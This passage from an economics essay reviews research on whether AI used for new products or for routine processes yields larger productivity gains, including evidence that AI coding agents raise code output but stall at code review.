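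Cutting labor costs raises the same measure through lower employment rather than higher revenue. In the appendix, firms that stressed product development expected 1.2 points more revenue growth in 2026 than firms that didn't, with no clear difference in employment. Firms that stressed labor costs expected employment to be one point lower, with no clear difference in revenue. Even if both kinds of firm achieved the same productivity gain, the consequences for their staff would be quite different.

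### Growth from products, productivity from processes

The best evidence that does not rely on executives' opinions comes from before generative AI. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured American listed companies' investment in AI by their employees' AI skills. They used the job histories of 535 million people worldwide and 180 million job advertisements. They scored each skill in the advertisements by how often it appeared alongside core AI skills such as machine learning, then searched résumés for the highest-scoring skills.

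They compared the change in each company's share of AI workers from 2010 to 2018 with its growth over the same period. An increase of one standard deviation in AI investment (a typical difference between companies) was associated with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employment and a 22.3% higher market value. Growth picked up two to three years after the investment. Companies that invested more in AI also obtained more trademarks and product patents, but not more process patents.

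Babina and colleagues conclude that AI helped companies grow mainly through new and improved products. But AI investment had no significant link with sales per worker or with total factor productivity, which measures output relative to all inputs. The main figures are a 19.5% rise in sales and an 18.1% rise in employment over eight years, which imply a rise of only about 1.2% in sales per worker. By the CFO Survey's measure, these fast-growing companies would hardly have gained.

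The study doesn't directly compare product uses with routine ones, because it counts AI workers without recording what they worked on. The researchers infer the importance of products from the patents and trademarks. This inference is reasonable, but a company that grew because AI improved its advertising might also have registered more trademarks as it expanded.

It also concerns companies that hired AI specialists, not firms that pay for a chatbot. In *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of company data on AI, Babina (2026) warns that researchers can reach different conclusions because their datasets cover different things. Some cover the invention of AI and others its use, and some include in-house work but not outsourcing.

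Newer work on AI-skilled staff complicates the case that product uses bring larger gains. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that AI investment has raised productivity in recent years but did not in the previous decade. They trace the gains to "organization capital", the lasting knowledge of how to produce efficiently that a firm builds up through experience. The gains came from AI jobs that involve building systems, organizing data or redesigning work. Babina estimates that they added about one percentage point a year to productivity growth from 2018 to 2024, with especially strong gains at firms that started with little organization capital.

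An insurer that rebuilds its claims department around AI is accumulating this kind of capital, even though its policies stay the same. The same line of research has linked AI-driven products to growth without higher productivity, and better processes to higher productivity. Which use brings the larger gain may depend on whether a reader cares more about growth or productivity. A shareholder might prefer a company that doubles in size, while an economist worried about living standards would care more about output per worker.

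The newer result seems to conflict with the CFO Survey, in which product development had the clearest link with productivity. Timing could explain the difference, because the survey covers one year of results and one year of expectations, and Baslandze and colleagues themselves expect gains from reorganization to take longer. The firms also differ, since most of those in the survey rent their AI, while the research on organization capital tracks specialist staff.

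### Builders, buyers and business functions

Calvino and Fontanelli's *AI Users Are Not All Alike* compares French firms that develop their own AI with those that buy it. AI users were generally more productive than other firms, but mainly because productive firms with good digital systems were more likely to adopt AI. After the study adjusted for this, the advantage largely disappeared for buyers but remained for developers.

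Developers can have routine uses, though, and buyers such as the contract-checking firm can have product uses. The finding would be evidence that product uses bring larger gains only if developers are much more likely than buyers to put AI in what they sell. They may be, because the German firms that mainly built their own AI were more likely to launch products new to the world. But developers also employ more specialists, who could make routine uses work better too.

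Fontanelli (2025) found that productivity growth became more volatile at firms that bought AI but not at firms that developed it, and that buyers with more computing engineers and technicians had less of this volatility. An average gain near zero for buyers could therefore reflect gains at some firms and losses at others.

A later paper, *Decoding AI* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2026), records which AI technologies French firms used in 2020 and 2022, and for which business functions. About 6% of firms used AI, most often for organizational processes and R&D. The paper examines which firms use which technologies and does not measure how much they gain. Its review of earlier research describes the evidence on productivity as mixed, with a positive effect in Germany and no significant link in the United States. Most of that research predates generative AI.

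Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, estimate separate effects for different uses of AI at French firms. They followed firms before and after they adopted AI and compared them with firms that had not. Sales and employment rose overall after adoption, but the change in employment varied by use. For example, employment grew at firms that used AI for computer security and fell at firms that used it for administration.

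These results don't show which uses bring the largest gains, because employment can fall when productivity rises. If AI let a firm handle the same paperwork with 3% fewer people, administration would look like the worst use by employment and one of the best by productivity. The study's other uses are marketing or sales, production, management, logistics and recruitment. It has no category for research and development, so even the study that separates uses most carefully can't compare new products with the rest.

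Some evidence points clearly to larger gains from routine use. Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, published by Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, found a positive link overall between AI adoption and labor productivity across Europe. Image recognition and process automation were the technologies most significantly linked with higher productivity, and the increase was most visible in marketing and sales.

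Automating a process and marketing existing products are ordinarily routine uses, so the result is at odds with the idea that firms must invent something new to gain from AI. Image recognition could be a product use, such as reading blood samples for a laboratory's customers, or a routine one, such as spotting faulty castings in a factory. The result doesn't necessarily mean that process automation brings the biggest gains, because a link can be highly significant by being consistent without being especially large. As with the French buyers, productive firms may also simply automate more.

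The Bank for International Settlements' *AI adoption, productivity and employment* tests causation more directly, by matching European firms with similar American ones to isolate the effect of exposure to AI. It finds that adopting AI raises labor productivity by 4% on average in the short run, mainly because firms invest more capital per worker. The study doesn't separate routine uses from product uses, but routine uses probably account for part of the 4%. If they had no effect and a quarter of adopters had a product use, the product uses would have to raise productivity by 16% on average.

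### How faster coding gets stuck in review

AI can speed up one step of a job without much effect on the finished result. Software development is the best place to observe this because companies keep detailed records of every step. It is also relevant to new products, many of which are largely software.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records of about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track their engineering teams. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trials took longer at some firms. The researchers compared the change at firms that had just adopted the tools with the change over the same months at firms that had not. The difference measures the effect of the tools if both groups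 would otherwise have changed in the same way.

After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of code for review. But the number of finished tasks and completed projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Bigger tasks would have hidden a real increase in output, but the researchers found no sign that tasks had grown.

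Code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. A simple calculation shows how this can absorb most of the gain. Suppose a new feature takes *c* hours to write and *v* hours to review, one after the other. If AI makes writing faster by a proportion *p* but makes review longer by a proportion *q*, output per hour rises by

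(*c* + *v*) / (*c* / (1 + *p*) + *v* × (1 + *q*)) − 1

If writing and review each take ten hours, writing 30% faster raises output by only 13% when review time stays the same. If review takes 15% longer, the gain falls to 4%.

*Writing vs shipping code*, by Demirer and two colleagues, reports the same pattern on a larger scale, with the effects of AI shrinking as work moves from writing code to reviewing it and releasing finished software. According to Quartz (2026), the latest tools led to 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases in a sample of more than 100,000 developers. A 20% increase in releases is still substantial, so bottlenecks reduce the benefit of AI without removing it.

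These results apply to both purposes, since somebody has to check the code whether or not the firm will sell it. A new product also requires further steps, such as finding customers, which may take much longer than the programming. Using AI to develop a product could therefore have a smaller effect on output at first than using it for a short routine job with few other steps.

Bottlenecks could also shift after March 2026, when the records end. If newer agents can take over much of the reviewing, firms may finish more of the software they write. Firms could also hire more reviewers or change what they send for review, the kind of reorganization that seems to have helped firms in the research on organization capital.

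### Whether better firms choose product uses

Even if firms that use AI for new products clearly outperformed firms that use it for routine tasks, that would not show that the products caused the difference. In a hypothetical group of 200 firms that all use AI, half are well managed and half are ordinary. Productivity grows by 2% a year at the well-managed firms and 1% at the others, whatever they use AI for. If 60 of the well-managed firms and 20 of the ordinary ones have a product use, average growth is 1.75% among firms with a product use and 1.33% among the rest, and the gap of about 0.4 percentage points comes entirely from management.

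This worry is realistic, because firms that adopt AI already differ from others. Aghion and colleagues found that French adopters were larger and more productive before they adopted AI. The same doubt applies to the link that Bonney and colleagues found between broad use and performance, and to the S&P 500 profit margins.

Babina and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to deal with the problem. They first checked that companies investing in AI had not been growing faster before they invested. They then used the fact that some companies had long recruited from universities with strong AI research. When demand for AI skills rose sharply after 2012, those companies could hire specialists more easily than others, for reasons that had little to do with their own plans for AI. These companies invested more in AI, and the extra investment predicted faster growth.

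This method would mislead if graduates of those universities helped companies grow in other ways. The researchers found that the universities' general strength in computer science or overall ranking did not explain the result, which makes this problem less likely. But the method addresses whether investing in AI causes growth, not whether product uses cause more growth than routine uses. To test that, researchers would need a factor that pushes some firms toward product uses in particular, and none of these studies has one.

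The CFO Survey instead asks executives to separate the effect of AI from everything else. If they can do this accurately, good management no longer distorts the comparison. But an executive who bought AI to develop new products is looking for extra revenue and may be quick to credit AI when sales rise, while one who bought it to speed up the accounts department may not think of revenue at all. General enthusiasm for AI is less of a problem, because it should have raised the results for every motive, and several motives showed no link with productivity.

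Even a perfect estimate of the gains for today's product users would be of limited use to other firms. The contract-checking firm knew of a job that landlords would pay for and AI could do. If the plumbing wholesaler launched an AI service that recommends pipe fittings, its customers might well prefer to keep phoning the three people in the office, who already know what they need.
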